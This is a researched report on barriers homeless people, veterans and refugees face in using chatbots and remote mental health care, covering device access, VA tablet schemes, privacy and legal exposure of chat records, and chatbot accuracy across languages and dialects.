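Groundswell, a British homelessness charity, interviewed 34 people at day centres in London and Kent for *Listen Up! Insight 3*. Just over half were sleeping rough or living in cars or tents. Nine in ten relied on smartphones to get online, but only six in ten had one of their own. Ten people had once owned a smartphone but no longer did. Three of those phones were stolen, four broke or went missing, and the owners gave away or threw out the other three.

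People who owned phones could not always use them. They charged them in libraries, pubs and train stations, and one described buying a coffee in a pub at 7:30 in the morning so they could plug in. Many had no reliable Wi-Fi, even in hostel rooms. A writer for the project who had been homeless said that libraries used to hand out computer passes at the counter but now require an address to register.

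Phone ownership among homeless people varies widely from place to place. Adams, Donaghy and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Interventions for Older People Experiencing Homelessness*, cite one study in which 95% had a mobile phone and 77% a smartphone, and another at a Texas shelter in which only 28.4% had a working mobile phone. Yet 88.6% of the Texas group used the internet at least weekly. Many of them must have been getting online some other way, perhaps on shared computers, which can be used for text chat but mostly not for video therapy.

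A chatbot suits an unreliable phone better than a remote appointment does in one respect. If the battery dies during a typed conversation, the user can carry on the next day, while a missed appointment may mean another wait. But when a patient stops turning up, a clinic can ring their hostel or send an outreach worker, which a chatbot company is unlikely to do.

Some automated programs also work on old handsets. Karim, the chatbot for Syrian refugees, worked by SMS, and in December 2024 OpenAI opened a US phone number that let people talk to ChatGPT from any phone for up to 15 free minutes a month. Adams and colleagues describe a pilot trial in Boston that texted homeless people appointment reminders and questions about their mood. Some participants said the texts felt like social support. The 62 participants had flip phones, but 31% still had trouble working them or were confused by them.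 Participants often lost their phones or had them stolen, and the researchers had to replace many. Those who got the texts missed 21.0% of their appointments, compared with 30.6% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Accounts, limits and age checks

Opening a chatbot account usually takes an email address or a phone number. People who change numbers every few months can lose their account and past conversations, because the company may send a login code to a number that no longer works. In April 2024 OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without signing up, although it didn't save their conversations.

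When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free ChatGPT users could send it ten messages every five hours before being switched to a smaller model. A person sending one message a minute would reach that limit ten minutes into a 50-minute conversation. A Plus subscription, which raised the limit, cost $20 a month, which would have been about 2% of the median income for the older people interviewed in Oakland. Companies change these terms often, but a free service that gets worse partway through a long conversation is a particular problem for people who have nobody else to talk to.

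Age checks are a newer requirement. In September 2025 OpenAI said that it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, treat people as under 18 when in doubt, and ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters that November. These measures respond to real harm to teenagers, but an adult mistaken for a teenager may have to prove their age. This is harder for a rough sleeper who has lost their passport or an asylum seeker whose papers are with the immigration authorities. A refugee who fears the authorities might give up when asked for documents, even if she has them. How often adults face these problems is unknown.

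### Tablets for rural veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the health service for veterans, began lending tablets with data plans in 2016 and greatly expanded the scheme during the pandemic. Patients qualified if they had no suitable device or connection and had difficulty attending in person.

Gujral, Van Campen and colleagues (2022), in *Mental Health Service Use, Suicide Behavior, and Emergency Department Visits*, compared 13,180 rural veterans who received a tablet between March 2020 and April 2021 with 458,611 who did not. All had used VA mental health care in 2019. The researchers looked at how each group changed over time because the groups differed at the start, with tablet recipients more often homeless and more often at high risk of suicide.

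After the tablets arrived, recipients had 1.8 more psychotherapy visits a year than expected, on top of about 5.5. Video visits rose by 3.5 a year, so about half of the added video visits replaced visits in person or by phone. Recipients' chance of an emergency department visit fell by 20%, and reports of suicidal behaviour or overdose fell by 22%, about 168 fewer a year across the whole group. The number of visits about medication didn't change significantly.

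These effects are large for a tablet, and the tablet may not account for all of them. Clinicians chose who got one, and a clinician who orders a tablet for a patient is usually planning treatment as well. Some patients may also have been referred at a low point and would have improved anyway. The two groups followed similar trends before the tablets were sent, apart from a slight rise in video therapy among recipients. That makes these explanations less likely, but without random assignment, the similar trends don't rule them out. The tablet also gave patients access to a human therapist, so the results don't show what effect a chatbot on the same tablet would have had.

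### Devices for homeless veterans

Results for homeless veterans were weaker. Adams and colleagues found that 45.9% of the 1,470 who received a tablet before the pandemic had a video visit within six months, most often for mental health care. Younger veterans were more likely to use the tablet, while Black veterans and those with a substance use disorder were less likely. Lost tablets don't explain the low figure, since *Increasing Use of Video Telehealth Among Veterans Experiencing Homelessness* (Garvin, Greenan and colleagues, 2022) reported equipment loss of under 4%.

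The figure is probably low largely because of the period it covers. *Overcoming Access Barriers for Veterans* shows that about 44% of all tablet recipients in a six-month period of 2019 used video care, compared with 58.4% of those who got their tablets in the first months of the pandemic. By the time of the largest evaluation, *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's Digital Divide Consult for Tablet Distribution* (Ferguson, Van Campen and colleagues, 2024), the rate was 63.0% for all 79,230 recipients studied and 62.0% for those whose referral mentioned homelessness or the VA's supportive housing programme. The gap between the two groups had almost closed, although some people in the second group had a home by then.

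The type of device seems to matter too. Wray, Van Campen and colleagues (2022), in *Crossing the digital divide*, followed 5,127 veterans in a supportive housing programme that helps homeless veterans rent a home and gives them a case manager. Of those who received a tablet, 67.4% had a video visit in the next six months, compared with 45.3% of those who received a phone. A bigger screen may make video easier, but the veterans chose their own device, and those who chose a phone may have been less interested in video. Phone recipients were also more often on low incomes (58% compared with 46%). They were less likely to have depression, so they may have had fewer therapy appointments.

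About 97% of people in both groups had a phone appointment in those six months. Among all recipients, video visits rose by an average of 3.4 and in-person visits by 1.4, while phone visits fell by 5.2, so the total number of visits hardly changed. The devices turned phone calls into video calls, which may be an improvement but isn't the same as reaching people who had no care. The study had no comparison group, and video care was becoming more common everywhere at the time.

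### Why many tablets went unused

Ferguson and colleagues evaluated a scheme in which the clinician had to confirm that the patient would need a video appointment within 90 days. Even so, 37% of recipients had no video appointment within six months, so lack of need is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Wray, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Obstacles*, surveyed 1,433 tablet recipients and then checked who had a video visit in the following six months. Among those who didn't, 42.5% had reported not knowing how to schedule one, 35.3% having a video visit cancelled or rescheduled, and 34.8% having past problems with video. Cancellations and past problems were almost as common among people who did use video, so these problems probably didn't stop many people from using it.

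Five other answers did predict lower use after adjustment for age, income, health and the other barriers. The last column of the table is a judgement about chatbots, which the survey didn't cover.

| Barrier reported | Drop in the chance of a video visit | Would a text chatbot avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty seeing or hearing | 19 points | Hearing yes, sight no |
| Belief that video care is poor | 12 points | Unlikely |
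| Nervousness about learning to use it | 12 points | Partly, since there is no call to join |
| No interest in video care | 11 points | For a few people |
| Not knowing how to schedule a visit | 10 points | Yes |

A one-off phone call to help people set up their tablets made no measurable difference. Garvin and colleagues interviewed 28 homeless veterans with a substance use disorder, and some said they never got the call or learned too little from it. They liked the tablet's data plan, which was often better than what they had on their own devices. But they had trouble getting started, and one veteran said "VA needs to make the iPad as easy to use as the telephone". They most often asked for training from other veterans who had been through the same things.

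People did better when equipment came with someone to help. Ferguson and colleagues found that 74.8% of veterans given a tablet for a specific mental health treatment programme had a video visit, compared with 57.3% of those given one because they had no car. In a Hungarian pilot covered by Adams and colleagues, 75 people in homeless shelters saw a doctor online every two weeks, with an assistant in the room and no need to own, charge or look after any equipment. They attended more than 90% of the planned appointments, and almost three-quarters completed all six.

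There is little other evidence on older homeless people. Adams and colleagues found only ten studies of digital programmes that reached homeless people over 50, none designed for that age group. More than nine in ten participants were in two studies of VA devices. The other studies were small and covered topics such as walking, giving up smoking and finding work. In one, 14 homeless veterans used a messaging device that sent them daily questions about their health. They were satisfied with it overall, but some found it impersonal.

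### How far equipment explains exclusion

A free phone and data would be enough for only a minority of excluded patients. Wright and colleagues grouped 204 patients, who were offline or went online less than daily, by the help they needed. Money alone would have been enough for 16.7%. Another 10.3% needed both money and support in using a device, 38.9% needed only support, and 34.3% wanted neither.

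Money matters more for the people who are worst off. Of the patients who were completely offline and had household incomes below £20,000, 71% (39 of 55) said they had no device or connection or couldn't afford one. They need equipment first, but the veterans' experience suggests that a third or more would still not connect once they had it.

A chatbot would probably have helped some of the veterans who didn't connect, mainly those put off by scheduling or by live conversation. One person told Groundswell that social anxiety made phone calls and meetings hard, but added, "emails and text messages, I can open up a bit more". Others disliked writing to services because they had to wait for an answer, and a chatbot replies at once. But a chatbot wouldn't have satisfied the several people who wanted a real person, or helped those who couldn't set up the tablet or wanted nothing to do with technology.

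Most veterans without a video visit were still receiving care. Almost all of those in supportive housing were already talking to the VA by phone, so replacing those calls with a chatbot would have given them worse care. A chatbot is more promising for people like the homeless people in Oakland, who had phones but no therapist. The veterans' studies can't show what such people would do with a chatbot, because every tablet went to someone who already had a clinician to refer them.

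Until 30 September 2027, a new rule lets the VA give tablets, smartphones, disposable phones and service plans to homeless veterans who couldn't otherwise stay in contact with its services, according to Task & Purpose's *VA will provide phones, rideshares to homeless vets*. Six months after handing out a phone, staff could ask each person whether they still have it, and whether they have used it to talk to a clinician, a chatbot, both or neither.

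## Privacy at home, in shelters and in company records

Someone with a working phone and enough data may still not want to use the phone to talk about her mental health, because people nearby might hear her or because she doesn't know who will see the record. Typing to a chatbot makes her much harder to overhear, but it also creates a written record of everything she says, which may stay on her phone and on a company's computers.

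### Being overheard

Wright and colleagues report that 21.6% of East London respondents had no privacy at home for online treatment, and that 34% thought a private space in a community centre or recovery college, which runs courses on living with mental illness, would help them get online. Privacy is probably even scarcer in hostels, but very few respondents lived in one.

In therapy by phone or video, people have to say aloud the things they may least want a roommate to hear. A mother who shares one room with her children in asylum accommodation can't describe an assault without them hearing. For someone with a violent partner, a call may be dangerous, and the therapist can't see who is behind the camera. Typing to a chatbot is silent and, from across a room, looks like texting a friend. The user can also stop mid-sentence when someone walks in and continue an hour later.

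This argument rests on how the technology works, and nobody seems to have tested whether people in crowded or violent homes confide more when they type. KFF's poll offers some indirect support: 36% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately, though that could mean away from family or away from doctors. Hynie and colleagues also cite studies in which people valued the anonymity of self-guided online programs, which are closer to chatbots than to video calls. One study involved Syrian, Palestinian and Lebanese people in Lebanon, and another involved Arab immigrants in Australia.

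Speaking to a chatbot gives up this advantage. Other people can hear the user, and as Just and Elvevåg point out, a voice also carries information about age, gender, language background, emotions and health. People who find reading and typing hard are the most likely to need the voice option, so they get the least privacy.

### Conversations saved on the phone

A typed conversation leaves a record of every word, whereas a phone call usually leaves only a number and a time in the call log. ChatGPT keeps conversations until the user deletes them, so anyone who shares the phone to save money, or demands to see it, may be able to read them.

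Deleting a conversation may not be enough to keep it private, because ChatGPT can also store "memories", details it carries from one chat into later ones. Unless users delete these separately, a suspicious partner could ask the chatbot what it remembers. Temporary Chat, a setting that keeps a conversation out of the history, solves much of this problem for people who know to switch it on beforehand. Teenagers can link their account to a parent's, and the parent may then get an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, even if the teenager is afraid of that parent.

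Officials inspect phones too. According to TechSpot, American police often find chatbot conversations this way, without approaching the company. A lawyer who specialises in such searches said that most people consent when officers ask, although they can usually refuse. Asylum seekers may have less choice. In 2022 the High Court in London ruled that the Home Office's blanket policy in 2020 of taking phones from people who arrived by small boat was unlawful. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 has since given officers a power to search such arrivals for phones and copy information from the phones if they suspect it relates to people smuggling. These searches could also expose months of chatbot conversations about a person's nightmares.

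### A clinician's duty and a company's terms

Law and professional rules require clinicians to keep what patients tell them confidential, with exceptions. For example, therapists in California must break confidentiality if they believe a client is a mortal threat to themselves or others, according to *California Therapists Criticize ICE’s Use of Minors’ Confidential Therapy Information*, a statement from the state's association of marriage and family therapists (CAMFT). Just and Elvevåg warn that chatbot users may feel cared for without having any of these protections. Chatbot companies also have legal duties, especially under European data protection law, but they write many of the rules themselves.

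The table compares a clinician's record with a personal ChatGPT account. The ChatGPT column comes mainly from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers Britain, and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026).

| | Clinician's record | Personal ChatGPT account |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | NHS rules generally keep adult mental health records for 20 years after the last contact | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, or longer for legal, security or safety reasons |
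| Other uses | Confidentiality law limits them | OpenAI may train models on it unless the user opts out; on the cheapest plans it may also affect which adverts appear |
| Warning others of danger | A duty in some places, such as California | OpenAI decides whether to contact the police |
| American lawsuits | A legal privilege usually keeps therapy out of evidence | No such privilege |
| Who can change the rules | Legislators, courts and professional bodies | OpenAI, within data protection law |

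A ChatGPT user can delete a conversation in seconds, whereas a patient who regrets telling a nurse something generally can't have it erased. But deleting the conversation doesn't remove text that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account and used for training.

People who don't pay get less privacy. In Britain and the rest of Europe, OpenAI asks users on its Free and Go plans for consent before using past chats to choose adverts. Those who refuse can either see generic adverts, which still draw on the current chat, or take an advert-free version with tighter usage limits. People on the Plus plan don't face this choice. The reports advertisers receive contain only totals, such as the number of clicks, so they don't reveal that a particular person is depressed.

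A company can also withdraw a privacy promise. Health in ChatGPT lets people connect their medical records, and OpenAI originally promised not to train its models on those records or on any conversation that used them, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in November, still rules out training on the records but now allows it on conversations that refer to them, unless the user has turned training off. Someone who relied on the original promise and never checked the settings has less protection than before.

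Privacy protections vary more among purpose-built chatbots. When a health service runs one, the patient's answers may become part of the medical record, as they do with the NHS referral chatbot Limbic Access, and are then covered by a clinician's duty of confidentiality. When a company sells an app directly to the public, the company's own terms apply. If the app runs on OpenAI's technology, OpenAI's consumer policies don't cover it. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and normally deletes it within 30 days, but the app's maker may keep its own copy for much longer.

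Mental health companies may also share customers' private information. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered BetterHelp, which sells online therapy with human counsellors, to pay $7.8 million. The commission had found that BetterHelp shared customers' health information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising after promising to keep it private.

### What police and courts can get

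OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American authorities the content of conversations. A subpoena, which is easier to obtain, is enough for details such as a name and email address. The company tells users before it hands over their data unless the law forbids this or circumstances are exceptional. Authorities can also ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, so deleting a conversation after an investigation begins may come too late.

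The number of requests is growing fast, according to OpenAI's figures for late 2024, OpenAI's figures for late 2025 and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page:

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in 62 of the 75 cases where governments requested it, affecting 84 accounts. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the chance that a government will request any one person's conversations is tiny. But the figures leave out US national security requests, lawsuits between private parties and searches of people's phones, and they don't show why the authorities wanted the data.

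Courts can also override deletion. In 2025, after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI calls this an overreach in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order covered the Free and Plus plans but not the versions sold to large companies and universities. It ended on 26 September 2025, though a month later OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September. People who had deleted painful conversations in those months could not be sure that OpenAI had erased them.

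Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand a person's chatbot conversations. TechSpot describes a *Washington Post* review that found such conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, probably an undercount because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager known as R.K.C. sued social media companies for allegedly harming his mental health. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark about a possible settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. Conversations with a therapist might not have been fully protected either, because people who sue over their mental health often lose the legal privilege that covers therapy.

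The fraud defendant Bradley Heppner tried to keep prosecutors from using his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The judge ruled against him, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The ruling concerned legal advice, not therapy, but American courts have not recognised any privilege for conversations with a chatbot.

### Who has most to lose

The best-documented case of a mental health record harming a refugee involved a human therapist. Kevin Euceda, a Honduran teenager, arrived in the United States in 2017 and had to see a therapist at a shelter for immigrant children. Dreier (2020) reported in *Trust and Consequences*, for *The Washington Post*, that Euceda believed the sessions were confidential and told the therapist that a gang had forced him to join when he was 12.

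Health officials passed the notes to lawyers for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) without telling him or his therapists. He went to his first hearing expecting to go free. Dreier told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) that ICE's lawyer instead questioned him about selling drugs and witnessing violence, and gave the judge the notes. By February 2020 the government had held him for more than 900 days.

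His was not the only case. *Bill would end practice of using confidential therapy notes*, from Senator Merkley's office, cites the *Post*'s finding that ICE regularly used such notes against children who had arrived alone, always without their consent. The Los Angeles Times editorial *When the U.S. uses migrants' therapy disclosures against them* (2020) points out that sharing the notes broke no law, and that the first therapist resigned when she learned they had been shared.

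A clinician's duty of confidentiality therefore protected Kevin less than it should have, because the government that wanted to deport him also held the notes. Who holds the record matters at least as much as whether the listener is human. If he had typed the same story into a personal ChatGPT account, ICE would have needed a warrant to get it from OpenAI, although it could have looked for it on his phone. He would probably have been safest with an independent therapist.

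Some fear that chatbot records could be used against refugees in similar ways, though there seems to be no public case in which officials have used a chatbot conversation against an asylum claim. Such a claim often rests on the applicant's own account, and officials look for contradictions. Someone who has talked to a chatbot about the same night a dozen times may have a dozen slightly different versions saved, some tidied up by the chatbot. The law firm Cohen, Tucker & Ades has cited the Heppner ruling as a warning to its immigration clients. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the first publicly known US order for ChatGPT data came from a unit of ICE, but it was part of a criminal investigation into a dark-web site.

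People on disability benefits could fear that a cheerful message about a good week will count against them. R.K.C.'s case shows how an opponent in a lawsuit can search chats for this kind of material, but no similar case over benefits appears to be public.

Others may fear that mentioning suicide will bring the police or lead to detention in hospital. The closest documented case involved threats to someone else. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and a court later sentenced him to eight years' probation. OpenAI can also give data to the police when it believes this is necessary to prevent a death. It gave data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. A clinician may also have to act when a patient mentions suicide, so telling a chatbot is not clearly riskier.

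Parents in a custody dispute may worry that the other parent will get their chats. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that come through a California court, but may object if the other side hasn't first tried to get the material directly from the user. In practice, a judge might order a parent to hand over the chats, though none of the cases TechSpot describes concerns custody. OpenAI's promise to notify users first would help only if the parent still reads the account's email and can find a lawyer in time.

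### Whether fear keeps people away

KFF found that 77% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about privacy and a quarter were very concerned.

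Going by the figures, about 79% of everyone else was concerned. Worry may therefore deter some people from uploading information, but most of those who did upload it were concerned too. KFF asked about documents, so the poll doesn't show how many people held back from describing their feelings. It also can't show how people behave when a leak could get them deported.

Studies of chatbot users can easily miss people whom fear has already kept offline. Wright and colleagues found that offline patients were more likely than other patients to say that worries about digital security and confidentiality held them back from digital health care.

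There is little evidence that fear of records kept refugees away even from remote care. Hynie and colleagues list confidentiality worries among the known barriers to mental health care for refugees and immigrants, and privacy concerns among the problems with remote care, but they don't estimate how many people stayed away for these reasons. When the *Post* published Kevin's story, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Condemns Unethical Sharing of Therapist Records in Immigration Cases* also raised the possibility that others would avoid treatment, but only as a concern. Nobody appears to have measured whether fear of records keeps refugees from using chatbots.

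Fear may deter people from some chatbots more than others. The woman in Namata's interviews who avoided GPs for fear of the Home Office would have the same reason to avoid a chatbot in the NHS App, which is linked to her identity. ChatGPT might feel safer to her because people can use it without an account, even though a clinician's duty of confidentiality would not cover what she typed. If many refugees think this way, fear would push them towards products with weaker legal protection than the services they avoid.

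A refugee can use a chatbot every day and never mention what happened to her before she fled, so counting users would not reveal this kind of caution. Anonymous interviews could show what refugees would not type and who they think might read it.

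## Skills, language and judging an answer

Someone with a phone, data and a private place to type still needs the skills to find a service, sign in, express their problem, understand the reply, judge whether it is right, and know when they need a person instead. A chatbot makes the early steps easier than a video appointment does, but it makes the last two harder because in a video appointment the clinician does much of that judging.

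### Finding a service and signing in

*Barriers and facilitators to seeking and accessing mental health support* (Nyikavaranda, Pantelic and colleagues, 2023), a review of nineteen studies of migrant women in Europe, found that lack of information, stigma, and religious and cultural beliefs kept women from getting help. Supportive GPs and religious leaders made it easier. People can open ChatGPT without a referral or any knowledge of the local health system.

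Purpose-built programs are harder to find. Step-by-Step is a five-week self-help course for depression from the World Health Organization. Users follow an illustrated story in an app or on a website and practise exercises such as slow breathing. Its content is fixed, so it isn't a chatbot, but using it takes many of the same skills. In *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees*, Burchert, Alkneme and colleagues (2026) describe recruiting people for the course in Germany and Sweden. Social media adverts and outreach brought in about 29 people a month in Germany and three in Sweden. When Syrian influencers began promoting the course, the numbers rose to 69 and 32, though the increase in Sweden soon faded.

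Signing in caused trouble too. Abi Ramia, Abi Hana and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility and uptake of a digital mental health intervention for depression*, report 34 interviews about Step-by-Step in Lebanon, including 14 with users, 11 of them Syrian. The most common complaints were:

- slow internet
- trouble setting a username and password, or forgetting the password after logging out
- two-step sign-in
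- too little space on the phone for the app
- old phones that ran the app badly, and changes of phone

Some people, mostly Syrians, forgot how to download the app. One helper who supported users said that Syrians and older adults struggled with it more than others. But most interviewees blamed dropping out on busy lives. Only four of the 14 users had dropped out, and the project's own staff interviewed them, so the interviews may understate the problems.

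Similar difficulties came up when researchers adapted the course for Germany, Sweden and Egypt. The 128 Syrian refugees in *User-Centered App Adaptation of a Low-Intensity E-Mental Health Intervention for Syrian Refugees* widely used digital technology, but technical skills and internet access were still problems. In the German trial, 36.8% of those offered the course had left by the end of the introduction and 66.6% by the end of the first session. Nearly half of the participants had started university, so poor education can't be the main reason. Burchert and colleagues suggest other reasons, including a lack of time, long questionnaires, content that seemed irrelevant and an app that was hard to navigate.

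A general-purpose chatbot avoids some of this because there is no appointment to book or link to join, and people can use ChatGPT without an account. They still need a password to save their conversations or to use a chatbot that belongs to a health service. Matlin, Hanefeld and colleagues (2024), in *Digital solutions for migrant and refugee health*, raise the possibility of introducing people to an app in person, which could help with passwords as well as doubts.

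### Older people and ordinary language

Most software makes people learn menus and commands. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, argue that chatbots could remove much of this difficulty for older people, who can ask for what they want in ordinary words and ask again if they don't understand the answer. They also warn that some older people may come to rely on a chatbot too much and use their own judgement less. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data. Few older Americans yet feel confident using chatbots.

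Teaching digital skills may help. In *A rapid review of the effectiveness of interventions for addressing digital exclusion*, Wale, Everitt and colleagues found 21 studies of digital skills support for people aged 60 and over, published between 2018 and 2023. All of them had results that favoured the support, but only three were randomised trials and most were of low quality. None dealt with language barriers.

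These courses mainly built general digital skills and confidence, which people need less for a chatbot than for a video call. One taught people to detect online deception, which is closer to what chatbot users need. But a chatbot's mistakes come in the same polite, confident tone as its correct answers, so they may lack the warning signs that help people spot a scam.

### Putting distress into words

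In a video appointment, the clinician may notice if a patient cries or falls silent. A chatbot user has to put the problem into words, which rules out people who can't write unless they can speak to the chatbot instead. Almost two-thirds of the Step-by-Step users interviewed in Lebanon listened to the audio recordings, which suited people who couldn't read or didn't like to.

Software can play recordings to users more easily than it can recognise what they say. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) reports that SeamlessM4T v2, a multilingual system, made 40 to 44 errors for every 100 words in Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages. A chatbot that relied on such a system would often misunderstand someone who speaks Pashto but can't write it, though commercial chatbots may use better systems.

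Dialect is another problem, as it was for the chatbot Karim. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026) points out that everyday spoken Arabic differs greatly from Modern Standard Arabic. According to *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage in post-conflict Arabic-speaking populations*, Syrian Arabic is almost absent from the public tests of how well programs handle language. There is therefore little evidence of how well models handle it.

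People also describe distress in idioms. In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected 247 phrases, nearly all in Indian languages, that people use when they are depressed, well, or in one of two kinds of mania. They used language models to turn each phrase into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, then had a program sort the lists into four groups, which would match the four states if the models had captured the mood. With the phrases in their original scripts, a model built for Indian languages got 31% right, while calling every phrase depressed would have scored 30%. After bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases into English, the best model for English got 81%.

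Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models can't represent moods directly from Indian languages. More encouragingly for chatbots, accuracy was 80% when Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases, almost the same as when the psychiatrists did. A model that can translate a phrase without losing its mood presumably captures much of its meaning. Two Indian translation tools did far worse, so it matters which model an app is built on.

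In this invented exchange, a Syrian woman in Germany writes to a chatbot in dialect. She says her heart is squeezed, she can't sleep, and every night she asks God to take back what He entrusted to her. A squeezed heart is an Arabic way of describing dread or grief. What God entrusted to her is her life, so she is saying that she wants to die. The chatbot takes both phrases literally. It asks whether the pain spreads to her arm and advises her to have her heart checked. It then says it is glad her faith is a comfort and suggests prayer and a breathing exercise before bed, and she thanks it and closes the app.

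The reply isn't rude or obviously false, so she has little reason to correct it. A Syrian nurse would probably have asked whether she was thinking of ending her life. A German nurse might also have missed the phrase's meaning, but could have seen her face and asked what she meant.

A strong current model might well recognise both phrases, but the mistake is plausible. Research cited in *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) found religious and therapeutic words about equally often in Arabic discussion of stress. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) found that models ranked the symptoms of depression in much the same order whatever the patient's culture, and that prompting them in the local language only partly corrected this.

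### Answers in other languages

A chatbot can explain something again in simpler words, or in another language, as often as the user likes. One Step-by-Step user skipped an exercise on listing things he was grateful for, because he didn't understand what to write. A chatbot could have given him an example.

Many refugees also have no therapist who speaks their language. *Understanding Psychologists' Usage, Knowledge, and Attitudes Toward Digital Mental Health Solutions* reports a survey of 81 psychologists in Sweden. Sixty had worked with refugees or migrants who spoke Arabic, Dari or Farsi. Three of the 81 were fluent in Dari or Farsi, and two had a limited understanding of Arabic. The realistic alternative to a chatbot with imperfect Arabic is often a conversation through an interpreter.

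There seems to be no published test of mental health answers in Dari or Tigrinya. The broadest test in other languages, *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026), covers detection rather than answers. It asked seven models to identify depression or suicidal thoughts in social media and blog posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. It scored them on F1, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every case without false alarms. On Arabic posts about suicidal thoughts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.85 without any examples, while Ministral, a small model that is cheaper to run, scored 0.34.

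Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back, and scores generally fell. GPT-4o's best result on the same Arabic posts dropped from 0.89 to 0.82. These models could already read the posts, so translation mostly lost information. It helped with the Indian phrases because the models tested on them could do almost nothing with the originals. An app that translates every message for an English-language program may therefore do worse than one whose model reads Arabic.

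That study had no English comparison, but other research does:

- *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) ran models on English mental health datasets and on Arabic translations of them.
- Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* covers answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to questions refugees ask about health care, asylum, schools and surveillance. Eight linguists rated the answers.
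- *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared the advice that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave people with diabetes.
- Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi (2025), in *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions*, summarise a test of ChatGPT's health answers in two Arabic dialects.
- MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models*, from a university in Abu Dhabi, covers general knowledge in languages including Amharic, a relative of Tigrinya.

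| Test | Language | Measure | Result compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health datasets | Arabic | Which version scored higher in 96 runs | English in 51, Arabic in 5, tied in 40 |
| Refugees' questions | Arabic, Farsi, Pashto, Sorani Kurdish | Linguists' ratings of accuracy, usefulness and empathy | Worse in all four, most of all in Sorani and Pashto |
| Diabetes advice | Arabic | Answers fully in line with guidelines | 77.5%, against 76.8% in English |
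| Diabetes advice | Arabic | Harmful answers or answers that contradicted guidelines | 13.8%, against 8.0% in English |
| Health questions | Tunisian and Jordanian Arabic | Quality score | Significantly worse in both, and worst in Tunisian |
| General knowledge | Amharic | Accuracy | 44% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 60% lower for GPT-4o |

The gap in written Arabic looks modest. On the mental health datasets, English was on average only about 6% better after the researchers excluded one outlier, and translation errors may explain part of that. The difference in harmful diabetes answers could be due to chance. The gaps in Pashto, Sorani and Amharic look much larger. A linguist from Respond Crisis Translation described some of the Kurdish output as "complete nonsense". The organisation provides human translators, so it has an interest in showing that machines fall short, but the ratings are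 public.

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably better, but some of the gap remains. *AfriGuard* (October 2026) found that models with stronger safety performance in English often had larger gaps between English and African languages. One exception was a model that its developers had adapted for African languages. It scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages when sorting prompts by type of risk, so adaptation can nearly close the gap.

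Switching to English may not solve the problem for someone who writes it poorly. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Lower-Quality Responses to Iranian Users* (2026) summarises MIT research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate and sometimes disparaging answers to people with weaker English or less schooling. These models are also old, but a refugee with little education could face both disadvantages at once.

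### Judging whether the answer is right

Patients rarely have to check a therapist's advice, because training, supervision and professional rules already guard against some bad advice. Chatbot users have to do more of the checking themselves, and the answer may leave out information they need to do it.

One question in the linguists' test came from an imagined undocumented migrant who had chest pain, night sweats and weight loss and could not see a doctor. In every run in a language other than English, the models listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused, said the symptoms were serious and urged the person to get medical care. It never refused in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. A Pashto speaker who got only the remedies would have no way of knowing that the same question in English sometimes produced a warning.

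Users can catch mistakes in advice about their own circumstances more easily than mistakes in medical advice. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, and most people who have fled the Iranian government would see the danger at once.

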